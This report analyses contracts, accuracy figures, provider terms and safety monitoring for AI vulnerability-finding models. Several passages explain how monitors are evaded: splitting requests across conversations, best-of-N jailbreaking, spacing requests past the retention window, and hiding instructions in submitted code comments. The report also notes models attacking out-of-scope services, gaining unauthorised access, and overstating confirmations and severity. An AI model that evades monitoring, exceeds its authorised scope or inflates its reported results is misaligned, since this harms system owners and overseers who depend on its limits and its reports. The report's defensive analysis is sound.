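A reproducible bug may still not be a vulnerability. In May, curl received a Mythos report with five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, each described as rechecked against the source code. After hours of review, curl's security team judged only one to be a vulnerability, and its severity was low (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). Of the other four, three were shortcomings already mentioned in curl's documentation and one was an ordinary bug.

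The model had checked its own work, as it does in Anthropic's *Claude Security*, which validates findings before showing them to users. Such checks reduce the number of bad candidates, but "confirmed" in a contract should mean that a qualified person who didn't run the model has agreed with the finding.

That person needs to know what the software is supposed to prevent. Nesbitt (2026) recommends that projects write down what they don't count as a vulnerability, so that any scanner can discard those reports before sending them. A buyer can attach the same kind of list to the contract. For example, if administrators are supposed to be able to delete any file, the buyer doesn't pay for a finding that they can.

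### Testing a patch

When the seller also supplies a fix, the usual test is that the patched program still builds and passes its existing tests, and that the original exploit no longer works. *PatchIsland* (2026) points out that a patch can meet all three conditions and still be wrong, for example by removing an important function that the tests don't cover.

*The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a useful control, in which the tester removes the patch and checks that the exploit works again. If the exploit still fails, something other than the patch may have stopped it. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, but the researchers took the results from the AI agent's own transcript without rerunning the tests, so a buyer should run them itself.

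Even this control uses only the exploit that the patch's author has already seen. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacked archives without checking where the files would go, so a malicious archive could write outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the project began rejecting any path that didn't start with the folder's name. That stopped the reported attack, but if the folder was called "target", a path into a neighbouring folder called "target_EVIL" still passed the check. The project closed this gap more than nine years later.

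Iranmanesh and colleagues had one AI agent patch 101 known flaws and another attack the patches. In 41% of runs, the attacking agent found a different working exploit after the patch had blocked the first. When the patching agent had to block those exploits too, its patches stopped 84.7% of attacks it had never seen, compared with 78.1% for a single attempt by Claude Code. A buyer should therefore withhold some exploits from the seller and use them only for acceptance testing. A timeout or a failed build should count as no result, because a broken test setup can look just like a successful fix.

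Unreviewed patches can also do harm. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 6,080 patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote on vetted accounts. Of these, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly, 20.1% fixed it but changed how the software behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. 1Password chose six flaws that needed complex fixes, and both models are now out of date, so current models should do better on ordinary flaws.

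Each attempt cost between $2.11 and $2.81. At a 26% success rate, a clean patch would take about four attempts and cost around $10. But someone also has to work out which of the four is clean, which would cost about $700 at 1.5 hours per patch and $120 an hour.

### How accurate the findings have been

Published accuracy figures range from 11% to 94%, mainly because they measure different things. Anthropic's biggest programme scans open-source software as part of Project Glasswing, and its running totals appear on a disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The table compares these totals with the results from Firefox and curl, Anthropic's figure for its Claude Security tool, and an older test in Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025).

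| Findings | Number checked | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing open source, to November 2026 | 6,376 of 37,966 candidates | Six outside security firms | 6,009 valid (94.2%) |
| Glasswing open source, rated high or critical by the model, to May 2026 | 1,752 of 6,202 candidates | Outside firms; Anthropic in a few cases | 1,587 valid (90.6%); 1,094 confirmed as high or critical (62.4%) |
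| Mythos Preview on Firefox 150 | Not published | Mozilla | 271 fixed: 180 high, 80 moderate, 11 low |
| Mythos on curl, May 2026 | 5 | curl's security team | 1 vulnerability (20%) |
| Anthropic's scanner on curl, November 2026 | 45 | curl's maintainers | 5 vulnerabilities (11.1%) |
| Claude Code on 11 web applications, 2025 | About 330 | Semgrep | 46 vulnerabilities (14%) |
| Claude Security, first three weeks | Not published | Not stated | Over 2,100 vulnerabilities patched |

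The 94.2% and the 11.1% are easier to reconcile than they look, because Anthropic's "valid" includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix because they fall outside what the project tries to protect against. By a similar standard, 41 of curl's 45 findings (91%) were real. curl also recently raised its bar for classifying a bug as a low-severity vulnerability.

The 94.2% figure can't be applied to the 31,590 candidates that the outside firms haven't reviewed, because Anthropic sends the firms the ones that look serious first. Maintainers haven't seen most of the valid findings. Anthropic has reported 5,087 findings to them, 1,862 after outside review and 3,225 without it. Maintainers have patched 629 of these, or 12%.

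In June the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking the public to trust it (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). The dashboard now publishes individual findings once their disclosure period ends, which partly answers his objection.

The Firefox figure is good evidence that the model finds real problems, because the people who maintain the code judged all 271 worth fixing. But it isn't an accuracy rate, since Mozilla didn't publish how many candidates it rejected.

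The figure for Claude Security is much weaker evidence. Anthropic doesn't say how many patches the tool suggested or describe any independent check that they worked. The model was Opus 4.7, so the figure isn't evidence about Mythos. In June, OpenAI published two more revealing counts for its own tool. People had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, while an automatic check had judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. A buyer that paid per fix would owe about seven times as much under the second count.

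### What checking costs

The example firm's staff have to check 20 candidates per engagement. The full test takes 1.5 hours per candidate, longer than the one hour assumed earlier for pricing. At $120 an hour, checking costs $3,600 per engagement, or $1,800 for each of the two accepted findings, which is three times the $600 the firm pays for the model. Over a year, checking takes 1,800 hours, roughly one full-time tester's work, and costs $216,000.

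The total falls quickly if more candidates are valid:

| Candidates | Accepted | Checking per accepted finding | Model per accepted finding | Total per accepted finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | $1,800 | $600 | $2,400 |
| 20 | 4 | $900 | $300 | $1,200 |
| 20 | 10 | $360 | $120 | $480 |
| 20 | 18 | $200 | $67 | $267 |
| 4 | 2 | $360 | $600 | $960 |

In each of the first four rows, checking costs three times as much as the model because the firm still does 50 runs and checks 20 candidates. In the last row, the model discards 16 bad candidates itself, so checking costs less than the model, provided the model doesn't also discard real flaws. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft relied on this kind of filtering to reduce thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

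An hour and a half may be too little time to check a real flaw. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that assessing a report takes "hours to days" and that better reports take longer. If the firm needed eight hours to check a valid finding and still needed 1.5 for a false one, checking would cost $5,160 per engagement, or $2,580 for each of the two accepted findings. If ten candidates were valid, the cost per finding would still be $1,140.

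The base fee in the contract suggested earlier for the firm would also have to rise, from $900 to $4,500, to cover $3,600 of checking.

### Who should judge

Everyone qualified to judge a finding has some reason to lean one way.

| Judge | What it knows | What it stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Client, when it pays for results | Its own systems and known flaws | Saves the fee by rejecting findings |
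| Provider, when it sells results | How the model works and what it did in each run | Earns the fee by accepting them |
| Software maintainer | What the code is meant to do; earlier reports | Less work, and fewer embarrassing advisories, if it calls a flaw minor |
| Bug bounty platform | Reports from many researchers, so it can spot duplicates | Repeat business from the companies that fund bounties |
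| Neutral expert | How to assess technical evidence, though it has to learn the system | Future appointments, which need the trust of both sides |

When a testing firm sells findings to a customer, the customer is in the first position and the firm is in the second.

Maintainers are usually the best judges of whether a bug matters, but they have no duty to answer and aren't party to the contract. A bounty platform isn't always available. The curl project ended its bounty and left HackerOne in February after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. The outside firms in Anthropic's programme are closer to neutral experts, although Anthropic hires them and acknowledges that they sometimes make mistakes.

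For a commercial contract, it makes sense for the buyer to judge first, since it knows its systems and needs to read the findings anyway. A neutral expert should decide disputes, with the maintainer's opinion as evidence if there is one. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The seller delivers up to 20 findings at a time, each with a working reproduction and a proposed severity.
2. The buyer has ten business days to accept or reject each one. A rejection must give a reason from an agreed list: it doesn't reproduce, it's a duplicate, the contract excludes it, or the severity is wrong.
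3. If the buyer doesn't reply, a finding that reproduced in the isolated copy counts as accepted, but at medium severity at most.
4. The seller has five business days to withdraw a rejected finding, correct it or send it to the expert.
5. The expert reruns the test and decides within another ten business days. The buyer pays for undisputed findings in the meantime.

The limit of 20 keeps the deadline realistic, because checking that many takes about 30 hours. Capping the severity when the buyer doesn't respond prevents the seller from profiting from an inflated score that nobody reviewed.

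An expert who spends four hours on a dispute at $200 an hour costs $800, which is also the difference between the fees suggested earlier for a medium finding ($200) and a high one ($1,000). Hiring an expert to settle a single dispute between those two ratings is therefore hardly worthwhile. The parties could save disputes for a quarterly review and have the loser of each one pay the expert's fee. They should name the expert in the contract, because they are unlikely to agree on one after a dispute has begun.

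### Where the test breaks down

Severity is the easiest part to inflate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and the maintainers' severity ratings for findings in Anthropic's public records that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A buyer who relied on Claude's ratings for 100 such findings would pay the high fee for about 40 that the maintainers considered less serious, which would add about $32,000 to the cost.

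Garrity also questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings are valid, because the records contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That argument is less convincing because Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn even when it has only edited the details and created a new entry.

If payment depends on a response from volunteer maintainers, a seller may not be paid for a good finding. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly so they have time to write patches. Maintainers have acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 findings Anthropic has sent them, so a seller paid on acknowledgement would still be waiting for payment on 29% of them. The seller would also have a reason to pester overworked maintainers. Payment terms should not depend on how quickly maintainers respond.

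Flaws in third-party code need a separate rule. Suppose the example firm finds a flaw in an open-source library that ten of its customers use. Each customer benefits from learning that it is exposed, so each could reasonably pay for the finding, but charging ten full fees would be hard to defend because the firm found the flaw only once. If its confidentiality terms let it reuse the finding, the firm could charge the first customer the full fee and the others only the cost of confirming that they are exposed.

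The customers can't fix the library themselves, and somebody else may fix it first. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The test should therefore be whether the customer's installed version was vulnerable on the day of delivery, not whether the flaw was previously unknown.

Fixes often arrive after the payment window closes, and "fixed" can mean several things. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses security fixes that a project has made in its main development code but not in a released version. Users of that version remain exposed, although the project's records show a fix. Once a patch is released, users are still exposed until they install it.

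For a customer's own software, the second payment should depend on a retest of the running system, with the 90-day limit suggested earlier applying if the customer delays. For third-party code, the seller should earn that payment by submitting a patch that passes the acceptance test, since neither party controls when the maintainer releases it. In both cases, the buyer could hold back a quarter of the fee for 30 days while someone tries to get around the patch with new exploits.

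## Setting terms on use, resale and shared findings

An acceptance test determines whether the example firm gets paid for a finding. Other terms establish whether the firm had permission to look for the flaw and whom it may tell. The provider sets many of these terms, and the firm's customers may never see them.

### Which documents apply

Anthropic's clients accept up to five layers of terms:

| Document | Who can read it | What it covers |
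|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms | Anyone | The basic sale, including a ban on unapproved resale |
| Usage Policy | Anyone | Acts that Anthropic bans for every user |
| Service Specific Terms | Anyone | Extra rules for particular services |
| Cyber Verification Program terms | Applicants | Use of models with loosened filters |
| Cyber Defender Partner Addendum | Applicants who want to serve customers | Work for those customers |

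Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* prevail over the Commercial Terms if the two conflict. They also require anyone joining a programme to accept any terms that programme has. Anthropic's public list of legal documents doesn't include the cyber programme terms or the addendum. Applicants see both in the portal and can download the programme terms, but a bank choosing a testing firm can't look them up, so it should ask the firm what they allow.

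The application can also limit what a client may do with the model. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) is an email that a client posted online in September, before the three tiers existed. In it, Anthropic loosened the filters only for the uses the client had described, and reserved the right to narrow or revoke access if the client did anything else. Under that rule, a firm whose application mentioned only website tests might not have been allowed to test phone apps.

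A client that gets access through a cloud host must also follow the host's policies. On Google's Agent Platform, Anthropic also requires an administrator to accept the Advanced AI Safety Addendum.

OpenAI's cyber terms are easier to find. *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, the Romanian version of an OpenAI application form, includes the full participant addendum in English. The addendum becomes part of the client's main contract, which may be OpenAI's standard agreement, a negotiated one or a separate version for Amazon Bedrock, so two clients using the same model can have different rights. OpenAI's *Service terms*, which override the main contract, have no section on Daybreak.

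The addendum uses the programme's old name, and OpenAI has since renamed the form (*Request Daybreak Access*), so applicants should check the wording they accept. In the older text, the client guarantees that its application is accurate. The text requires the client to report material changes, but then treats failure to report any change as a material breach, meaning a serious violation of the contract. If the example firm bought a rival with 30 testers, it should tell OpenAI in writing, and it would be safest to report smaller changes too.

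### What clients may do with the model

Anthropic approves internal use first. This covers work on a client's own systems, as well as bug bounty research and reporting flaws to software makers if the client does these independently and not for a customer.

OpenAI lets Daybreak clients test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services". These rules seem to let a retailer test a supplier's ordering system with the supplier's consent, because the retailer is protecting itself. The example firm couldn't test the same system for a fee, even with the same consent, unless it joined OpenAI's partner programme.

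Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans finding or exploiting flaws without the system owner's authorisation. It allows testing if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorisation, or stays within the scope of an authorised bug bounty or disclosure policy. According to the document archive ConductAtlas, the current version took effect on 12 November 2026.

Neither this policy nor OpenAI's addendum requires the authorisation to be in writing. A phone call might be enough, but the firm would have no proof if the owner later denied agreeing, so a signed document for each test is worth having whatever the provider requires.

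Authorisation to test one system doesn't extend to a customer's other systems. OpenAI defines cyber abuse to include dual-use activity "in excess of granted authorization". If a customer approves a test of its website and the model goes on to test the payroll database, the testing firm has exceeded its permission, even though the customer owns both. The firm can't blame the model, because Anthropic makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools. A model like GPT-5.6-Cyber, which sometimes attacked out-of-bounds services in OpenAI's tests, could put even a careful firm in breach.

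Both providers also restrict who can use the model. OpenAI approves particular user IDs and API keys, which the client may give only to its own personnel with a valid need. The client is responsible for everything anyone does with them. It is unclear whether "personnel" includes freelance testers. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply, so the example firm should ask before giving a freelancer one of its spare seats.

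Anthropic also bans some acts in every tier. Clients can't use the model to interfere with elections, extort people, cause physical damage, destroy data or equipment on a large scale, or carry out denial-of-service attacks. They can't make requests that openly state a malicious purpose either.

Some of these bans are stricter than the Usage Policy. The policy makes an exception for authorised testing in the section that covers denial-of-service tools, but the programme's ban on those tools has no exception. A client should assume that the stricter rule applies. The ban on stated malicious intent will mostly catch careless attackers, but it could also catch a tester who asks the model to play a gang that wants to ruin a hospital. Red Team Access allows testers to imitate real attackers, but it would be safer to describe the attacker's techniques than the motive.

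In the September email, Anthropic also said it would keep blocking command-and-control infrastructure, the servers that send orders to compromised machines. Red teams often use these servers in authorised exercises. Anthropic's current list of prohibitions doesn't mention them, and Red Team Access allows clients to build offensive tools, so Anthropic may now permit them. A firm that depends on them should check with Anthropic before it applies.

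A testing firm could break other rules by accident. The Usage Policy bans prompt injection (planting instructions that make a model misbehave) against Anthropic's products without Anthropic's permission. A customer whose chatbot runs on Claude may therefore be unable to authorise a prompt injection test on its own. The policy also bans training another model on Claude's output without permission, which would stop the firm from training its own cheap scanner on a year of findings.

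The Commercial Terms contain a broader restriction. An earlier version, archived by ConductAtlas, bars customers from using the service to build a competing product. Anthropic sells its own code scanner, so a security vendor should ask whether the clause covers building a rival scanner.

Governments can get different terms. Anthropic may adjust its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI adds restrictions for its government programme. Contractors may use the model only to support the approved government work, not for their general corporate security or products they sell.

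### Three ways to serve customers

Anthropic's requirements for approving customer work, such as checking a hospital's patient portal, depend on how much control the customer would have over the model.

In a managed service, the hospital hires a testing firm, whose staff direct the model, review its work and send a report. The hospital never writes a prompt or sees the model's raw output. In a constrained product, hospital employees submit the portal's code to a scanner and get a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't direct the model. In an unconstrained product, employees could type their own instructions, including one to attack a different hospital.

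| Form | Anthropic, December 2026 | OpenAI partner programme |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Accepting applications | Offered, with the partner's staff operating the model |
| Constrained product | Accepting applications for Defense Access, with data retention on | Offered as an integration with limited workflows and selected outputs |
| Unconstrained product | Not yet available | Not offered |

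When Anthropic extended Mythos 5 to more defenders, it argued that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model, and its order follows that argument. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes the result as access through partners' security tools, with limited direct interaction. Raw output is also a risk, because a transcript might contain a working exploit that the final report would leave out.

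The boundaries are less clear in practice. A customer of a managed service can still ask the tester to "try the payroll server next", so the protection depends on the tester's willingness to refuse. Someone could also steer a constrained product indirectly by hiding instructions to the model in the comments of the code they submit. Removing the chat box doesn't prevent this, so the vendor has to test for it.

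Reports create another problem, because the acceptance procedure suggested earlier requires a working reproduction of each flaw, and the model will often have written it. It is reasonable to call the script a finished deliverable if a tester checks it, removes anything unnecessary and adds instructions, but it is raw output if the tester pastes it in unread. A firm should describe its reproductions when it applies, so that Anthropic can object before a customer receives one.

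OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program* follows similar principles, but its admission process is less predictable. A company submits an interest form, and OpenAI contacts it if its workflows look suitable. The two then build and validate the service together before launching it. OpenAI promises no timetable, whereas Anthropic has a standard form and a target review time.

OpenAI may offer more than Anthropic to the partners it accepts. They can use either Daybreak tier for customers, while Anthropic limits constrained products to Defense Access. *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* (Ticong, 2026) presents OpenAI's programme as a new option for firms that run security for other companies. But Anthropic's form is easier to plan around for a small firm with customers waiting.

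### What the example firm registers

Once the firm has Red Team Access, and before its first customer engagement, an administrator registers its testing service in Anthropic's portal. The firm's answers might look like this:

| Anthropic asks for | The firm's answer |
|---|---|
| How the service runs | Penetration tests, each with the customer's signed authorisation, in a workspace used only for customer work |
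| Who operates the model | The firm's 40 testers, and nobody at the customer |
| What customers receive | A report reviewed by a tester, with steps to reproduce each accepted finding |
| Security contact | The head of security operations |
| Company officer who signs off | The name and title of the chief technology officer |

The administrator also has to accept the partner addendum. The firm can't edit or withdraw the form after submitting it, so its lawyer should read the addendum first.

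Anthropic approves each service, not each customer, so one registration should cover all 60 engagements a year if they are all penetration tests. A code-review subscription would need its own registration. The firm would also have to be careful about putting a "retest" button on a customer website. If the button started a model run, the website would probably count as a constrained product, and Defense Access doesn't cover penetration testing.

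Serving customers without approval violates the programme terms and can get the firm removed. Other partnerships with Anthropic don't replace that approval. The *Claude Partner Network Agreement*, which covers a general programme for business partners, gives members no right to use or resell Claude.

### Resold and stolen access

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) quotes NCSC officials, who attribute the attacks' speed and low cost to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to other people's model accounts, so buyers avoid the provider's checks. Much of the attack software began as tools for red-teaming, which is the example firm's business.

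Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that underground sites were selling jailbroken models and AI hacking services. A vetted account with few filters would presumably be worth more there than an ordinary one. However, the NCSC didn't claim that anyone had resold a restricted model, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports its view that AI tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

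A client might not notice the theft when it reads its bill. The example firm's monthly bill for Mythos 5.2 averages $6,000. A thief who used as many tokens as a full engagement would add $1,200, which the firm could mistake for the cost of a busy month.

Anthropic's Usage Policy bans reselling Claude or relaying requests to it without authorisation, and specifically mentions services that route requests through consumer subscriptions. It also bans giving access to someone Anthropic has banned. OpenAI's addendum prohibits clients from sharing their credentials, and from sharing or selling "access to the capabilities" behind them without OpenAI's written consent. This second ban covers a client who keeps their credentials secret but runs prompts for an outsider. Clients must also report suspected unauthorised use immediately.

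These clauses bind only the people who accept them, so OpenAI can't enforce them against a thief or use them to control a model that anyone can download from another company. They do give the provider grounds to cut off a client who sells access, and the client a reason to look for leaks. The hardware keys and short-lived credentials required at the vetting stage probably do more to prevent theft.

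### The dispute over Glasswing's findings

A client that finds a flaw in widely used software could help protect other people by sharing it. When Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April, its agreements kept findings confidential, partly at the partners' request. Quartz (2026) reported a concern that disclosure could make the partners targets for attackers.

Anthropic loosened the rule on 18 May. Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026) reported that partners could now warn others who might have similar vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, they could share findings with other security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, if they followed responsible disclosure norms. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as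 the programme matured.

It was also under political pressure. In a letter sent the same day, Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Other critics had objected that secrecy disadvantaged smaller organisations because they had access to neither the model nor its findings.

Secrecy helps because, until a patch exists, criminals can use a detailed report as instructions for an attack, and a partner that describes flaws in its own systems shows them where to start. But if one of 1,000 companies using the same faulty library finds the flaw and keeps it secret, the other 999 remain exposed.

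That silence also protects them for less time than it used to, because several companies now sell models that can find such flaws. Before Anthropic reported the flaws it found, maintainers had already patched some of them, which shows that secrecy doesn't stop others from finding the same flaws.

The case for disclosure is strongest for shared software. Gottheimer's principle is too broad if it also applies to a flaw in a bank's private payment system, because few outsiders could use a warning to protect themselves. Even for shared software, a client can often tell people to turn off a feature without explaining how to exploit the flaw. Such a warning still carries some risk, because an attacker with a capable model may need only the name of the feature to find the flaw.

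Anthropic's May decision allowed partners to share findings but didn't require them to. The company's public guide to the current programme allows coordinated disclosure within the programme's rules but doesn't explain those rules. Applicants should check the programme terms for limits on sharing findings, especially if their customers expect warnings.

### Coordinated disclosure and its deadlines

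In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainer. The maintainer confirms it and prepares a patch, and the two agree when to publish. The finder also sets a deadline, because otherwise the maintainer could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely without users knowing.

Ninety days is a common disclosure deadline, long used by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in popular software. If a patch arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install it. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps finders and software makers work together, has traditionally allowed 45 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, finders often allow only about a week.

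Suppose the example firm reports a library flaw on 1 March and follows Project Zero's timetable. If the maintainer releases a patch on 20 April, the firm can publish the details on 20 May. If there is still no patch by 30 May, the firm can publish them then.

AI makes 90-day disclosure deadlines harder to meet, because a model can find flaws much faster than volunteers can fix them. By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported, though many of those reports may have been recent. Publishing every unpatched flaw after 90 days could expose many users at once, while very long extensions would leave them unaware of the danger. Reporting the most serious flaws first, with patches included, makes more sense.

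The firm's customer contracts can restrict it from sharing what it finds. If a bank's confidentiality clause covers everything the firm finds during a test, the firm may be unable to tell a software library's maintainer about a flaw that affects thousands of other users. The parties should agree on disclosure terms before the test, because a bank that has just learned it is vulnerable has little reason to allow disclosure.

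### Four draft clauses

A small firm that applies through a portal will probably have to accept the provider's wording, while a large client may be able to negotiate. Any testing firm can use the authorisation and disclosure clauses below in its customer contracts.

The purpose clause should describe the work precisely enough for someone else to recognise a violation:

> The client will use the model only for penetration tests of its customers' systems and for research on software running on its own machines. It will ask the provider before starting any other kind of work.

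A contract clause that limits use to listed purposes has a weakness, because two people with different purposes can send identical prompts. The list can also become outdated, since a firm that starts offering incident response may forget to ask the provider to add it. Broader wording would avoid that problem but would give the provider less to enforce.

For authorisation, the document should identify the systems and the person who approved the test:

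> Before each test, someone with authority over the systems will sign a document that lists the permitted addresses, dates and methods and names a contact who can stop the test. The client will block the model's traffic to all other addresses.

The person who signs may not control everything on the list. A company's website might run on a rented server shared with other businesses, and the company can't consent for them. Addresses can also change hands during a long test, so the firm should check them again before each session. The provider can't see the signed document or the network block unless it asks for evidence.

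The resale clause has to cover free favours as well as sales, and relayed prompts as well as shared passwords:

> Only the client's named staff may direct the model or see its unreviewed output. They will not run prompts for anyone outside the approved service, whether or not that person pays. The client will report a suspected leak within 24 hours of discovering it.

An employee could still paste in a friend's prompts, which would look like ordinary work. The 24-hour period also starts only when the client discovers the leak, which could be months after it began.

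The disclosure clause needs different rules for private systems and shared software:

> The customer decides who may learn about flaws in its own private systems. If the client finds a flaw in software that others also use, it will report the flaw to the maintainer within five business days without naming the customer. The client may warn other users once a patch exists or after 90 days, or sooner if attackers are using the flaw.

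Leaving out the customer's name may not be enough to hide its identity. If only three banks use a particular payment library and one of them has just announced a security test, a reader could guess which bank is the customer. The clause also lets a customer stay silent about a flaw in its own website that puts its users' data at risk, unless the law requires it to tell them. Because the clause is part of a contract between the firm and its customer, it can't override a confidentiality rule in the provider's terms, so the firm must check those terms before promising to warn anyone.

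## Deciding who keeps the records and reads the alerts

A testing firm that resells its access, or attacks a server without authorisation, breaks its contract. The model's provider may never find out without a record of what the firm's staff asked the model to do. But that record also describes how to break into the systems of the firm's customers. Since June 2026, providers and their business clients have been working out who should store these records and who should read the alerts that automated monitoring sends when use may break the terms.

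### Why checking single exchanges fails

Under ZDR, a classifier checks each prompt and response, and the provider then discards the text. An attacker can get around this by spreading the work across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A defender might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

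Attackers can also get past a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests by trying repeatedly. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. If each has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this technique as a reason for storing records, along with espionage and extortion campaigns that can be detected only across many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

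A stolen login is especially hard to spot at a penetration-testing firm, because the thief's requests for exploits look like everyone else's. The timing or the targets might reveal the theft. For example, an account normally used to test hospital websites during the day might start attacking banks at 3 a.m. Monitoring software needs records of the account's earlier use to detect that change.

Stored records can also show when a model exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions three incidents the company reported on 30 July, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

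It's less clear how long the records need to be kept. The Stack quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as saying that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". Anthropic chose 30 days, but Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that it hasn't argued that detection needs exactly that long. An attacker who sent one suspicious request every five weeks would never have two on record at the same time, though few attackers would be willing to work so slowly.

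### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic finished an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards by 2 April, according to its Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. The resulting rule took effect on 9 June. It applies to "Covered Models", Anthropic's term for models powerful enough to need extra safeguards, and Anthropic's service terms state that it overrides any earlier ZDR promise. It works like this:

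1. Anthropic stores every prompt and response for at least 30 days. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the records stay with the host.
2. Automated systems analyse the stored text for patterns of misuse.
3. If they flag a conversation, one of a small group of approved Anthropic reviewers can read it. A log that reviewers can't alter records each time they do.
4. Anthropic decides whether to act against the account.
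5. After 30 days the system deletes the text, unless it has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

The exception for flagged text matters more to a testing firm than to most clients, because the firm routinely builds exploits, which the software scans for. The records kept beyond the 30 days could well be those with the most dangerous contents. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and get a log of who has looked at their data.

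Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists three versions each of Mythos and Fable. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, which the Cyber Verification Program also offers, aren't on the list. But the programme can set its own conditions, so it may still require retention when a client uses those two models through it.

### What regulated firms objected to

Anthropic wrote in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that it expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw a risk to its business if competitors didn't follow.

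Anthropic says banks, hospitals and law firms generally accepted the security argument, but many found data retention hard to reconcile with their obligations. A company that lets another vendor hold sensitive data may have to notify all its customers and change its contracts. It may also have rules about who can see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Help Net Security observes that these firms objected only to who would do the review, since they already employ people with the clearance to do it.

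OpenAI announced an alternative on 19 August, and Anthropic followed 13 days later with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic had worked on EFS with more than 100 companies, including members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest US banks. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. Competition probably helped too, because a bank unhappy with Anthropic's rule could now go to OpenAI.

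### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

With EFS, the client can keep its prompts and responses in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. The client decides who has access and logs each use. Automated systems run by Anthropic or the cloud host check a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities or the use of stolen credentials. Anthropic hasn't published the length of the window.

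When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case". The client's security team can collect the case from its storage or have it sent to the system the team already uses for other security alerts. Pogorelec reports that a case contains no prompts or responses, so a reviewer has to look up the conversation in the stored records. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud host can read the conversation. According to Help Net Security, the client has to provide the staff to review the alerts.

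Client-held storage, client-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. A contract should name the ones the client has turned on, because "EFS applies" alone doesn't specify who holds the data.

### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing (PSP), gives the provider slightly more information. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two forms. In the first, the content stays on infrastructure the client controls. In the second, OpenAI stores the content, but the client holds the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them.

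In both forms, software looks for patterns across related interactions. The client gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the account. A client that wants to appeal can share the relevant records.

| | Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic, EFS with all options on | OpenAI, PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic or the cloud host | Client | Client, or OpenAI |
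| Who holds the keys | Anthropic or the host, unless the client adds its own | Client | Client |
| What the software reads | Stored prompts and responses | A rolling window of traffic | Related interactions |
| Who sees an alert | Anthropic | Client | Client in full; OpenAI sees category and severity |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Client's staff | Client's staff, unless the client shares it |
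| Who must act | Anthropic | Client | Client investigates; OpenAI can restrict the account |

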